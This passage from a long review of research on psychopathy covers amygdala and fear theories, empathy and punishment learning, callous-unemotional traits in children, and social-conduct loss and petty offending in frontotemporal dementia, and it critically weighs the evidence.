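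The violence inhibition theory predicts this result, which is hard to explain by a general lack of emotion. But the study could have missed a reduced response to threats, because with groups this small, even a true difference of two-thirds of a standard deviation would be statistically significant only about half the time. A single dissociation like this could also arise just because the threatening slides were more striking than the distressing ones.

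Other experiments have found weak reactions to threats. In 1957, Lykken sounded a buzzer before giving people an electric shock, and those with psychopathy sweated less while they waited for it. Verona, Patrick and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding across studies from the 1950s to the 1970s that used shocks or loud noises, though results for heart rate were more mixed. These results may not conflict with Blair's experiment. Blair showed people pictures of threats, which couldn't hurt them, while Lykken's participants had to learn that the buzzer meant pain was coming. People with psychopathy might react normally to frightening things they see but weakly to signals of future harm.

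Newman and his colleagues offered another explanation in 2010. They showed prisoners letters whose colour indicated whether a shock might follow, and measured how strongly a sudden noise startled them. When the task was to report the colour, prisoners with psychopathy had a normal fear reaction. When they had to attend to another feature of the letter, their reaction was weaker than other prisoners'. Lykken's theory can't easily explain this, because people who lack the capacity for fear should lack it whichever feature they attend to.

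### Learning from punishment

In 2004, Blair and colleagues tested learning in people with psychopathy and a comparison group, with about 20 people in each. Numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, and participants decided whether to respond to each. Each response won or lost between 1 and 2,000 points, depending on the number. People with psychopathy responded to losing numbers more often than the comparison group did.

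Both groups learned better when they could win more points, but only the comparison group learned better to avoid a number when it lost them more points. So people with psychopathy could learn from consequences and tell large rewards from small ones, but the size of a punishment made little difference to their learning.

The original violence inhibition theory can't explain this, because nobody suffers when a participant loses points. Blair had by then developed a broader theory, in which the amygdala helps people learn to associate their actions with many kinds of unpleasant outcomes, including another person's distress. A child who doesn't learn from his sister's tears should therefore also be slow to learn from losing pocket money. The broader theory explains more results, but it is harder to distinguish from Lykken's.

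### Empathy on request

People with psychopathy may have more capacity for empathy than they usually use. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched clips of hands, including hands being hurt. The participants first simply watched, then watched again while imagining what the person felt, and finally experienced the same things themselves (*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*). The researchers could then see how much each person's brain activity while watching overlapped with their activity while feeling pain.

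When they simply watched, the offenders had less of this overlap than the comparison group. When the researchers told them to imagine the other person's feelings, the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests they rarely empathise spontaneously but can do so deliberately. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* also found that people with high psychopathy scores could increase their emotional response to unpleasant pictures when asked.

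In a larger experiment published the same year, however, instructing psychopathic prisoners to think about another person didn't produce a normal reaction. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* asked 121 prisoners to imagine painful accidents happening to themselves or to someone else. Those with high psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined their own pain. But when prisoners imagined another person's pain, those with higher Factor 1 scores had weaker responses in the amygdala and the insula, a region involved in feeling pain and other bodily states.

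The two results might be compatible if Meffert's offenders followed the instruction by imagining that the hand in the clip was their own. Their brain activity would then look like empathy even if they felt no concern for the other person. Neither experiment can settle this, because activity in a pain-related region doesn't show whose pain someone is thinking about or whether they would try to stop it.

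### Taking another person's perspective without being asked

Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018 in a task that involves no emotion. Prisoners saw a cartoon figure standing in a room with dots on the walls and reported how many dots they could see. The figure was irrelevant to the task, but most people answered more slowly when it faced only some of the dots and so saw fewer than they did, apparently because they couldn't help registering what it saw.

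This slowed prisoners with psychopathy less. But when asked to report what the figure could see, they did as well as the other prisoners, and their own view interfered with their answers just as much. Prisoners who were less affected by the figure's view also tended to have more assault charges. According to Medical Xpress (2018), the researchers concluded that people with psychopathy consider others' thoughts only when it helps them achieve a goal. This would explain how a con man can read a victim well while he wants her money, then give no thought to how she feels about losing it.

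*Rational, emotional, or both?* describes the same distinction between spontaneous and deliberate processing in several areas of research. People with psychopathic traits usually do about as well as others on tasks when explicitly asked to take someone's perspective, and worse when not asked. This difference could also help explain why studies of their cognitive empathy have had conflicting results.

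But the dot task may not measure perspective-taking. Gardner and Thorn, in *Submentalizing*, describe the objection that the figure simply directs people's attention to one side, as an arrow would. If so, Drayton's prisoners were good at ignoring a distraction, which is what Newman's theory predicts. Testing the same prisoners with an arrow in place of the figure would help show whether their problem is narrow attention in general or something specific to people. If their attention is narrow in general, they would ignore the arrow as well as they ignored the figure, whereas with a problem specific to people, the arrow would slow them as much as it slows anyone else.

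### The dispute over the evidence

Eisenbarth and colleagues pooled 131 results from eight studies of psychopathy and responses to emotional tasks. If psychopathy involved a general lack of emotional response, higher psychopathy scores should have gone with weaker responses. The overall correlation was −0.01 (plausible range −0.11 to 0.09). For Factor 1 alone it was 0.02, so the lack of a relationship isn't just due to the two factors cancelling out.

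This is a serious problem for the claim that people with psychopathy are unemotional across the board, but much less of one for the experiments above. Eisenbarth and colleagues left out brain imaging and bodily measures such as sweating, so their analysis doesn't test Blair's or Lykken's findings. To compare clinical and questionnaire measures, they could use only studies that had both, a small fraction of the 80 otherwise suitable articles. They also combined tasks as different as naming expressions, gambling and rating pictures. They say it would be unwarranted to treat the result as a firm answer, and they still call the evidence for emotional impairments "dramatic and substantial".

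Summaries of the brain-imaging research make it look more consistent than it is. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) compared 38 original studies of brain structure with 45 reviews of such studies.

| | Results with no significant difference, original studies | Results with no significant difference, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All brain regions | 507 of 791 (64%) | 90 of 1,001 (9%) |
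| Amygdala | 6 of 13 (46%) | 3 of 116 (3%) |

The positive results for the amygdala also disagree. Four showed a smaller amygdala in psychopathy, one a larger amygdala, one an unusual shape and one a more complicated relationship with size. Someone who read only the reviews would not learn this. Fifteen of the 45 reviews recommended practical uses, such as taking brain abnormalities into account when judging criminal responsibility, and those fifteen were no more accurate than the rest.

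Defenders of the brain theory can reply that counting null results exaggerates the inconsistency. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and if there were no differences, we would expect about 5% of results to be positive, not 36%, though selective publication could account for some of the excess. An amygdala of normal size might also work abnormally, which structural scans can't detect. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020) reviewed scans of both structure and activity and concluded that abnormalities in the amygdala and connected regions seem to accompany the core traits. But this is one of the reviews that Jalava and colleagues examined, and 78 of the 81 structural results they counted in it were positive, so it isn't an independent check on their criticism.

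Studies of brain activity are inconsistent too. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* found little difference in amygdala activity between people with high and low psychopathy scores when they simply looked at unpleasant pictures, and cites two studies in which high scorers had stronger amygdala responses than usual. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, recorded brain waves in 231 New Zealanders recruited through advertisements for people who were impulsive, had criminal convictions or were good at conning others. They found no significant correlation between any group of psychopathic traits and their measures of the brain systems for reward, threat and conflicting goals. Scalp recordings reveal little about the amygdala, but the result is still evidence against a simple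 link between psychopathy and low sensitivity to threat.

The findings that depend on where people direct their attention have held up better in this dispute, partly because they predict inconsistent results. If people with psychopathy react weakly only when they are busy with something else, a study that asks them to concentrate on an emotional picture should find little difference between them and other people. This explanation would be more convincing if large studies of prisoners had confirmed it by varying only the instructions.

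### What people with psychopathy want from others

A weak reaction to distress removes a reason not to hurt people without providing a reason to hurt them. For *Inverted Social Reward* (2014), Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues asked 505 adults online what they enjoy about other people. Those with more psychopathic traits reported more enjoyment of cruelty, such as embarrassing others (a correlation of 0.70), and less enjoyment of kindness and fairness (−0.45). Psychopathic traits were almost unrelated to enjoyment of parties and other group activities (0.08). Psychopathy therefore seems to change which parts of social life are rewarding rather than reduce social reward in general, which is what the social motivation theory says autism does.

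Foulkes and colleagues call this an inverted pattern, in which cruelty is enjoyable and kindness isn't. But a correlation can't show that, because it would be just as high if nearly everyone disliked cruelty and people with more psychopathic traits merely disliked it less. The two questionnaires also overlap, since someone who admits on one to being callous will probably admit on the other to enjoying callous behaviour.

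Brain scans hint that some people with psychopathy do enjoy others' pain. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking* (2013), the experiment with 121 prisoners, found that among prisoners with high psychopathy scores, those with higher Factor 1 scores had a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they imagined another person in pain. This region is central to reward, but it also responds to surprising or important things that aren't pleasant.

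Another possibility is that fear itself is less unpleasant for them. In *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal*, Schneider, Hofmann and Mokros (2025) had 211 adults rate frightening pictures and respond to them with approach or avoidance movements. People with more Factor 1 traits rated the pictures more positively (0.37) and were slightly quicker to approach them. The convicted rapist quoted at the beginning said that being frightened wasn't unpleasant. If he was telling the truth, he could have shared his victims' fear without wanting it to stop, because affective empathy leads to concern only if a person would want the shared feeling to end.

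People with psychopathic traits also place less value on other people's gains. *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample*, which seems to describe the same research as the study by Nero and colleagues mentioned earlier, compared 278 adults who had high psychopathy scores with 427 others. The typical discount rate, *k*, was about 0.36 among the high scorers and 0.07 among the others. By the formula in the previous section, a reward for someone at a social distance of 10 keeps 22% of its value for a typical high scorer and 60% for a typical comparison participant. Even for the closest person, it keeps 74% and 94%, respectively.

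Of the three groups of traits on the questionnaire, only meanness predicted steeper discounting once the researchers took the others into account. Boldness, which includes fearlessness, did not. So a person can be fearless without neglecting other people's interests, as S.M. also suggests. (Some researchers think low fear contributes to meanness as well, in which case it could still have an indirect effect.)

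People who give a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues found that 19 such donors had a larger right amygdala than 20 other people, and that it responded more strongly to frightened faces. A later study found that donors discount strangers' interests much less than most people do. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, describe a single spectrum of emotional processing, from muted in callous criminals to enhanced in extreme altruists.

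The contrast between donors and people with psychopathy resembles the opposite effects of missing and extra copies of the Williams syndrome genes. But 19 donors is a small sample, and the evidence that people with psychopathy have a small or underactive amygdala is inconsistent.

### Why amygdala damage does not make people callous

S.M. is warm towards others, and the South African women find the thought of killing someone unbearable. If a faulty amygdala were enough to cause psychopathy, at least some of these patients should be cold and exploitative. Defenders of the amygdala theory could answer this in several ways.

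The patients might have lost the amygdala too late. S.M. could already have learned to dislike making people cry, whereas a child whose amygdala had worked poorly from birth might never learn this, so research on callous children is an important test. But evidence from monkeys gives this explanation little support, because very early amygdala damage made them more fearful of each other, which is not what we would expect in an animal model of psychopathy.

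Psychopathy may also involve the failure of only certain functions of the amygdala. The South African patients, whose damage is mainly in the basolateral part, resemble people with psychopathy in some ways. They learned poorly from losses in the raffle experiment, and they steeply discounted the interests of distant people. But people with psychopathy sometimes harm others for gain, while these women refused to harm one person even to benefit many. Damage to the basolateral amygdala seems to make people unwilling to give money to strangers without making them willing to hurt them.

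A third answer is that psychopathy requires a motive as well as a missing restraint. Someone who doesn't fear punishment but has no wish to dominate or exploit others has little reason to mistreat them. Amygdala damage might remove fear without creating that wish or reducing the pleasure a person gets from being kind. The causes of psychopathy would then have to include differences in regions involved in reward and in weighing options, such as the striatum and the prefrontal cortex.

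The amygdala's most plausible remaining role is making people notice distress and learn from it. S.M. can recognise a frightened face when someone tells her to look at the eyes, much as Meffert's offenders had more normal brain responses when told to empathise. Both may lack a reaction that normally directs attention to other people's feelings. Unlike the offenders, S.M. cares once she knows that someone is uncomfortable, as she showed in the personal-space experiment. Her concern must depend on something other than the amygdala, and the lack of such concern is the feature of psychopathy that most needs explaining.

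## How callousness develops in children

An adult being assessed for psychopathy has had decades to get used to other people's distress, so it is hard to tell whether they ever cared about it. Researchers therefore also study callous-unemotional traits in children and adolescents, which are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. A parent might report that a boy doesn't mind who gets hurt as long as he gets what he wants.

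Callous traits in childhood are a risk factor for adult psychopathy, and genes explain much of why some children have more of them than others. But these traits can change, and parents probably have a modest influence on them.

### Callousness as part of a diagnosis

Conduct disorder is a persistent pattern of aggression, deceit and rule-breaking. It affects about 3% of young people worldwide (Thomson, James and colleagues, 2026, *Callous‐Unemotional Traits and Aggression*). The two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, let clinicians add the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" if the child also has callous-unemotional traits. ICD-11 also allows it for oppositional defiant disorder, a related diagnosis for defiant and angry children.

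*Maternal psychopathic traits prospectively predict youth callous-unemotional traits* (Thomson and James, 2026) cites research in which about 19% of young people with conduct disorder met the specifier for limited prosocial emotions. *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits* (Todorov, Kohls and colleagues, 2024) put 297 of 885 such young people (34%) in callous groups, but sorted them by questionnaire scores instead of the clinical criteria. By either measure, most young people with conduct disorder aren't especially callous. Many may hurt people in a temper and regret it afterwards.

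### What twins can and cannot show

Twin estimates of heritability, like those for eye-looking, come from dividing the variation in a trait into genetic influence (*A*), environment that makes twins alike (*C*) and everything else (*E*), which includes experiences only one twin has and errors of measurement:

- correlation between identical twins = *A* + *C*
- correlation between fraternal twins = *A*/2 + *C*, because they share on average only half of the genes that vary between people
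- *E* = 1 − the correlation between identical twins

*The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that callousness in British seven-year-olds correlates at 0.65 between identical twins and 0.37 between fraternal twins. This gives *A* (genetic influence) = 2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56, *C* (shared environment) = 0.09 and *E* (non-shared environment and measurement error) = 0.35. The paper's full statistical model gives almost the same estimates.

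Parents can matter even when *C* is low. If a mother is warmer to one twin than to the other, the effect of that difference is part of *E*. Parents' influence can also be part of *A*. Suppose a baby's genes make him dislike being held, his parents cuddle him less as a result, and this makes him callous. An identical twin would get the same treatment for the same reason, so the whole chain would count as genetic.

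*Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005) was the first twin study of high levels of psychopathic tendencies in young children. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins, and the researchers picked out children with very high scores and checked how far their twins' scores fell back towards the average. If identical twins stay closer to the extreme than fraternal twins do, genes contribute to extreme scores. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* lists the results:

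| Extreme trait | Heritability | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Antisocial behaviour with high callousness | 0.81 | 0.50 to 1.12 |
| Antisocial behaviour without high callousness | 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.70 |

Many researchers think callous children misbehave for different reasons from other children, mainly because of this study. But the last two ranges overlap, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. When the team tested twins from the same group again at age nine, the heritability of antisocial behaviour in callous children was 0.75. This supports the high figure, but it isn't an independent replication.

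### Calm and anxious callous children

Some callous children are calm and others are very anxious. According to a popular theory, the calm ones, called primary, mostly inherited their callousness, while the anxious ones, called secondary, shut down their feelings in response to abuse or other adversity. If the theory is right, genes should contribute less to callousness in anxious children.

An earlier test, *Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, found heritabilities of 0.75 in callous children with low anxiety and 0.66 in those with high anxiety. The difference wasn't significant, but the anxious group had only 119 children. Tomlinson and colleagues used much more data, from 6,743 pairs of British twins and about 600 pairs from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan. They estimated how *A* and *E* changed as anxiety rose, instead of dividing the children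 into two groups.

In both samples, *E* was larger in more anxious children, as the theory predicts. This could mean that individual experiences matter more in anxious children. But *E* also includes measurement error, and mothers may find it harder to judge how callous an anxious child is. The British questionnaire was also not very reliable.

The result for genes is much less certain. Genetic influence fell significantly with anxiety only in the British sample, and only if the researchers assumed that the effect of the twins' shared environment didn't vary with anxiety. In a more flexible model without that assumption, genetic influence rose. Tomlinson and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a statistical artefact, because the shared environment had so little effect overall, and they describe the flexible model as fitting only slightly better. But in their own figures it was ahead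 by 131 points on AIC, a measure that rewards close fit and penalises complexity, and a lead of 10 already counts as large. The published coefficients imply that genes explain 87% of the variation among the least anxious children in the simpler model, but only 29% in the flexible one. We therefore can't conclude much from the study about whether genes matter more for callousness in calm children.

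The results of Todorov and colleagues also fit badly with the idea that only anxious callous children have suffered adversity. They studied 195 callous young people with low anxiety and 102 with high anxiety. Both groups reported more abuse and neglect than typical young people, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. For emotional neglect, their average scores were 11.9 and 11.8, against 8.0 for typical young people. Only about 100 of the callous participants had answered these questions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Young people with conduct disorder who weren't callous reported about as much maltreatment, so maltreatment doesn't explain why some young people with conduct disorder are callous and others aren't.

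### Children adopted at birth

Adoption studies can separate genetic and parental influences that twin studies mix together, because one mother provides the child's genes and another provides the home. In 2016, Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 American children, half of whom had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. The biological mothers answered questions about their own antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute toy clean-up and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callousness.

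Children were more callous if their biological mothers, who hadn't raised them, reported more severe antisocial behaviour. An increase of one standard deviation in the mother's antisocial behaviour went with an increase of 0.16 standard deviations in the child's callousness. An effect this small can be consistent with the much larger twin estimates, because a mother passes on only half her genes and antisocial behaviour is a poor measure of callousness.

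Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous (−0.19), even after the researchers accounted for how callous the children had been at 18 months. Praise also seemed to cancel the inherited risk. The effect of the biological mother's behaviour was 0.24 when the adoptive mother gave little praise and 0.01 when she gave a lot.

This is some of the best evidence that parents matter, since the adoptive mothers shared no genes with the children. But the mothers who gave the praise also rated the children. A mother who praises everything may describe any child as kind, which would hide inherited differences as well as lower the average callousness score. The children were also only toddlers, and *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* cautions that a lack of remorse at preschool age usually doesn't indicate a stable trait.

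*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a related study of what children in the same families had inherited. Fearless biological mothers had children who were more fearless at 18 months and more callous at 27 months, although very positive parenting reduced this risk. Mothers who were less inclined towards closeness with others also had more callous children. Fearlessness alone isn't enough to make someone callous, as S.M. shows, but it may be more dangerous in a child who also cares little for company, since neither punishment nor the loss of a friend would bother him much.

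### Warmth and discipline

Warmth means noticing what a child feels and responding kindly, while discipline means setting limits and dealing with bad behaviour. Parents can be strict and warm, or lax and cold. Hyde's measure has elements of both warmth and discipline, because praising a toddler for picking up toys is affectionate but also trains him.

*Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits* (Paz, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) examined which aspects of parenting matter most. The researchers used 74 measures of how parents in poor rural areas of the United States treated their children between the ages of six months and seven and a half years. They trained a program on three-quarters of the 792 families to predict the child's callousness at 12 to 14, then tested it on the rest. Parenting predicted 8.2% of the variation in callousness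 and 4.5% of the variation in conduct problems.

Ten of the 14 most useful predictors of callousness were measures of sensitivity, such as warmth and attentiveness, and nine of the 14 came from the first three years. Paz and colleagues conclude that early sensitivity is especially important. But about two-thirds of all their measures concerned sensitivity and more than half came from the first three years, so 14 measures drawn at random would have included about nine measures of sensitivity and about eight from the first three years. The comparison with conduct problems is more informative, because only five of the 14 best predictors of conduct problems concerned sensitivity and another five concerned discipline, which made up just 17% of the measures.

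The two best predictors of callousness were both measures of how parents said they reacted when their child, at nearly five, was upset. Parents of children who later became callous were less likely to say they offered comfort or helped solve the problem. This fits the idea that children learn to respond to distress partly from how others respond to theirs.

Parental warmth may also affect how aggressive callous children become. Thomson and colleagues followed 148 adolescents with conduct disorder for six months. Callousness predicted an increase in planned aggression, such as hurting someone to get something, only in those whose mothers were cold or hostile. But the adolescents rated their parents at the end of the six months, so some mothers may have become colder because their children had become more aggressive.

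### Children's effects on their parents

It is hard to stay warm towards a child who shows no affection or remorse. A mother might hug her son less because he pushes her away, and shout at him more because he ignores her quiet requests. Paz and colleagues say their study's design couldn't test for such effects, or for the influence of genes that parents and children share.

When cold parents have callous children, either the upbringing or shared genes could be the cause. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, found that parents with more psychopathic traits were harsher and less warm, and had more callous children. In the study by Thomson and James, mothers who reported little empathy or guilt had adolescents who were more callous a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for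 the adolescents' initial callousness. The mothers' manipulativeness and impulsiveness made no significant difference.

Studying adopted children rules out shared genes as an explanation, but the children can still provoke harshness or discourage praise. Hyde's adjustment for callousness at 18 months makes it less likely that the children caused the whole effect, but a mother may still respond to signs of coldness that a questionnaire misses. A randomised trial of parent training avoids this problem because parents are assigned to the training at random.

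### From faces to feelings

A baby who doesn't look at faces misses many chances to learn what other people feel. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, tested whether this could lead to callousness. When 213 babies were about five weeks old, an examiner held each one on her lap and scored how far the baby's eyes and head followed her face and then a red ball. Parents rated the babies who had followed the face less, relative to the ball, as more callous at two and a half. Poor tracking in general didn't predict callousness.

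The effect was modest. Infants whose preference for the face was one standard deviation weaker showed roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more callousness. It is also unclear which mechanism was weak, because the newborn reflex that draws infants to faces seems to fade at about this age. An early lack of interest in faces might also lead to many kinds of social difficulty, including those of autism.

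The psychologist Mark Dadds has proposed that callous children look too little at their parents' eyes, so even sensitive parents have less effect on them. Bedford and colleagues describe a study in which Dadds's team watched boys aged 5 to 16 with their parents. Boys with high callousness made less eye contact with both parents, although their mothers looked at them normally, and a later study found the same. But Bedford's team found no sign that sensitive mothers had less effect on babies with a weaker preference for faces.

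In an earlier experiment, published in 2006, Dadds and colleagues found that callous boys had trouble recognising fearful faces but, like S.M., improved when told to look at the eyes. That improvement doesn't show that looking at people's eyes would make the boys care about them, since a bully may study his victim's face to see whether a threat is working.

### Brain responses in young people with conduct problems

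If callous children react weakly to fear, their amygdala might respond less to frightened faces. *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems* (Berluti, Ploe and Marsh, 2023) pooled 23 brain-imaging studies covering 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. In those with conduct problems, the right amygdala responded less to unpleasant pictures and to fearful faces. The left amygdala's response didn't differ between the groups.

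Berluti and colleagues expected the weakest responses in the most callous participants, but found no relationship between callousness and the amygdala's response. This counts against the theory that a weak amygdala response causes callousness in particular, though not decisively. They could compare only the average callousness of each study, and these averages were nearly identical in the studies of fearful faces, so they could easily have missed a relationship between individuals' callousness and their amygdala responses.

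In searches of the whole brain, no difference across all tasks survived correction for the number of places tested. For pictures of people in pain, differences in three regions did survive, but only three studies contributed to that result. The amygdala might also respond weakly because callous participants spend less time looking at the eyes of a frightened face, which gives it less to respond to. Future studies should therefore track participants' gaze in the scanner.

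### How long callousness lasts

How callous a child is at 7 only modestly predicts how callous they will be at 16. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 pairs of British twins between those ages. The average score fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.6 out of 14, and the correlation between scores at 7 and 16 was 0.31.

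If scores followed a bell curve at both ages, that correlation would mean that only about 22% of the children in the most callous tenth at 7 were still there at 16. Part of this movement is measurement error, but correcting for the questionnaire's imperfect reliability raises the correlation only to about 0.4. Some of the children who leave the top tenth may also fall only slightly below it.

Callousness isn't very stable in diagnosed adolescents either. In Thomson and James's sample, scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.39, and the average rose slightly.

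Genes, as well as experience, contribute to these changes. Takahashi and colleagues estimated that genes explain 77% of the differences in children's starting level of callousness and 44% of the differences in how it changes. The genetic influences on the two were mostly different, so a child could become more or less callous at 13 partly because of genes that had little effect at 7.

### Adapting parent training

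Standard parent training teaches parents to reward good behaviour and respond calmly and consistently to bad behaviour. Callous children benefit from it, but their conduct problems are worse than other children's both before and after the training. Paz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which treatments that involved parents reduced callousness itself, but explained only about 1% of the variation in it. This equals a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

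Adapted versions of parent training put more emphasis on warmth between parent and child. This is worth trying because adults with psychopathy learn poorly from punishment but normally from larger rewards, and callous children may too. Tomlinson and colleagues report that programmes designed for callous children can produce larger gains. In one trial of adapted parent training, both calm and anxious callous children improved. The anxious children improved faster but lost their gains sooner after treatment ended, so they may need longer support.

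Successful training wouldn't prove that a lack of warmth had made the children callous. A treatment can correct a problem that its absence didn't cause, as glasses do for short sight.

### Whether concern needs input to develop

An innate drive might need certain experiences to develop. For example, the monkeys raised without seeing faces did not form normal face patches. Concern for others could develop in a similar way if, as Blair proposed, children learn not to hurt people by repeatedly feeling bad when they make someone cry.

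Children may become equally callous for different reasons. Suppose the amount a child learns depends on how often he notices distress multiplied by how strongly he reacts. A boy who notices 80% of the time and reacts with a strength of 1 learns 0.8 per occasion. A second boy who reacts as strongly but notices only 40% of the time learns 0.4, and so does a third who notices 80% of the time but reacts half as strongly. The second and third boys might end up equally callous, but teaching them to look at faces would help only the second. Studies that measure callousness with a questionnaire don't distinguish between them, which may be one reason why the results on eyes, the amygdala and treatment are so modest.

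Ordinary family life, and even a cold or fairly bad version of it, is probably enough for most children to develop concern for others. Most of the young people with conduct disorder in the study by Todorov and colleagues weren't callous, although they reported about as much abuse and neglect as those who were. Hyde's results suggest that children who inherit a weaker reaction need more encouragement than others to develop the same concern. If that is right, kindness is partly innate and partly learned in every child, but differences in upbringing matter most for those whose innate reaction is weak.

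## Losing empathy and social conduct in frontotemporal dementia

Most people who develop behavioral-variant frontotemporal dementia had learned to care about others, unlike callous children, who may never have learned to care much. They had decades of ordinary marriages, jobs and friendships before the disease began. If their kindness had become habits and rules through experience, it might survive damage to the brain systems that first made other people's feelings matter to them.

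Patients with frontotemporal dementia can usually still say which acts are wrong, but many do them anyway. It is harder to tell whether they have stopped caring, lost the ability to hold back, or both.

### How the disease begins

The six core features are disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive behaviour, changes in diet, and trouble with planning and mental flexibility. Three are enough for a "possible" diagnosis, so two patients can have very different symptoms. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a clear decline in everyday functioning and a scan that shows shrinkage or low activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes, according to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*. Among 11 patients in *Clinical characteristics and neuropsychiatric profiles of young-onset dementia*, seven lost empathy early, six became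 apathetic and five developed repetitive or compulsive behaviour.

In a typical case, a man in his fifties might start making crude remarks to strangers and stop asking how his wife is. He still remembers appointments and finds his way around, so his family may blame stress or the marriage. He is unlikely to notice the change himself. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that patients tend to overestimate their own empathy and social skills.

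All this can delay a diagnosis for years. *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates* (Rouse, Husain and colleagues, 2025) included 26 patients with the behavioral variant. On average, their symptoms had begun 6.2 years before the study, but they had been diagnosed only 1.7 years before it. By then they scored 22% on a scale of everyday functioning, compared with 95% for healthy people.

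### The first regions to fail

The disease usually damages the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex early on. The anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, seems to matter for motivation.

In some patients the damage is worst in the right anterior temporal lobe, which stores knowledge about people, such as what a facial expression means. *Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy* says that losing this knowledge most often appears as a loss of empathy. A woman who no longer understands what tears mean won't comfort her crying daughter, even if she would want to help someone she knew was sad. The left side probably matters too, since Rouse's team cites evidence that social knowledge declines with damage to both temporal lobes.

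In 2006, William Seeley and colleagues identified a type of cell that might explain why the disease damages the insula and cingulate first. Von Economo neurons are large, spindle-shaped cells with long axons, found mainly in these two regions. Seeley's group found that these neurons degenerate well before neighbouring cells, as Nitrini (2008) describes in *Selective vulnerability of von Economo neurons in frontotemporal dementia*.

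Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013), in *von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*, confirmed this in a larger sample. They counted von Economo neurons in the right anterior cingulate of 21 people who had died with the behavioral variant, 10 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 without dementia. In the 13 patients whose brains showed only early damage, the number of von Economo neurons per 10,000 neighboring neurons was down by 53%. A general loss of neurons can't explain this drop, because it would have reduced both counts.

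It is tempting to conclude that these are the cells of human social feeling, but there are several problems with this idea:

- They make up only 1–2% of the neurons in their layer of the anterior cingulate, so *The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* considers it improbable that their loss alone explains the region's severe shrinkage.
- They share a chemical marker with some neighbouring cells of a more ordinary shape. Gami-Patel, van Dijken and colleagues (2019) concluded that this whole population is vulnerable in patients with a mutation in the gene *C9orf72*, as the title *Von Economo neurons are part of a larger neuronal population* indicates.
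- Some people with Alzheimer's disease have similar behavioural symptoms, but Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022), in *The behavioral variant of Alzheimer's disease does not show a selective loss*, found that their von Economo neurons had not been hit selectively.
- Macaques have these cells too, and nobody knows exactly what they do, according to *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex*.

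The cells are a good clue to where the disease starts. They say much less about how empathy works.

### Theft, trespassing and public urination

Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the records of 2,397 patients at a memory clinic in San Francisco for words such as "arrest" and "shoplifting". They found behaviour that could count as criminal in 64 of 171 patients with the behavioral variant and 42 of 545 with Alzheimer's disease. It was among the first signs of illness in 14% of the patients with the behavioral variant and 2% of those with Alzheimer's.

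Other methods give higher figures but a similar contrast. *Guilty by suspicion?* used caregiver interviews, and *Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) averaged the results of earlier studies.

| Study | Behavioral variant (%) | Alzheimer's disease (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liljegren and colleagues, clinic records | 37.4 | 7.7 |
| *Guilty by suspicion?*, caregiver interviews | 54 | 12 |
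| Schroeter and colleagues, average across studies | 52.8 | 12.3 |

General cognitive decline can't explain these rates, because people with Alzheimer's disease have plenty of it too. One woman with Alzheimer's returned a pie to a shop, where staff told her she could exchange it another day. A few weeks later she picked out a pie there without paying, and maintained that she had forgotten. By contrast, a 59-year-old woman with the behavioral variant kept visiting someone else's property every day, although she knew she could be prosecuted. She also enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce.

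Most of the offences are minor. "Criminal" behavior in these studies includes urinating in public. Only 6.4% of Liljegren's patients with the behavioral variant were violent, and about half of those were only verbally violent. A specialist clinic may also attract the most striking cases.

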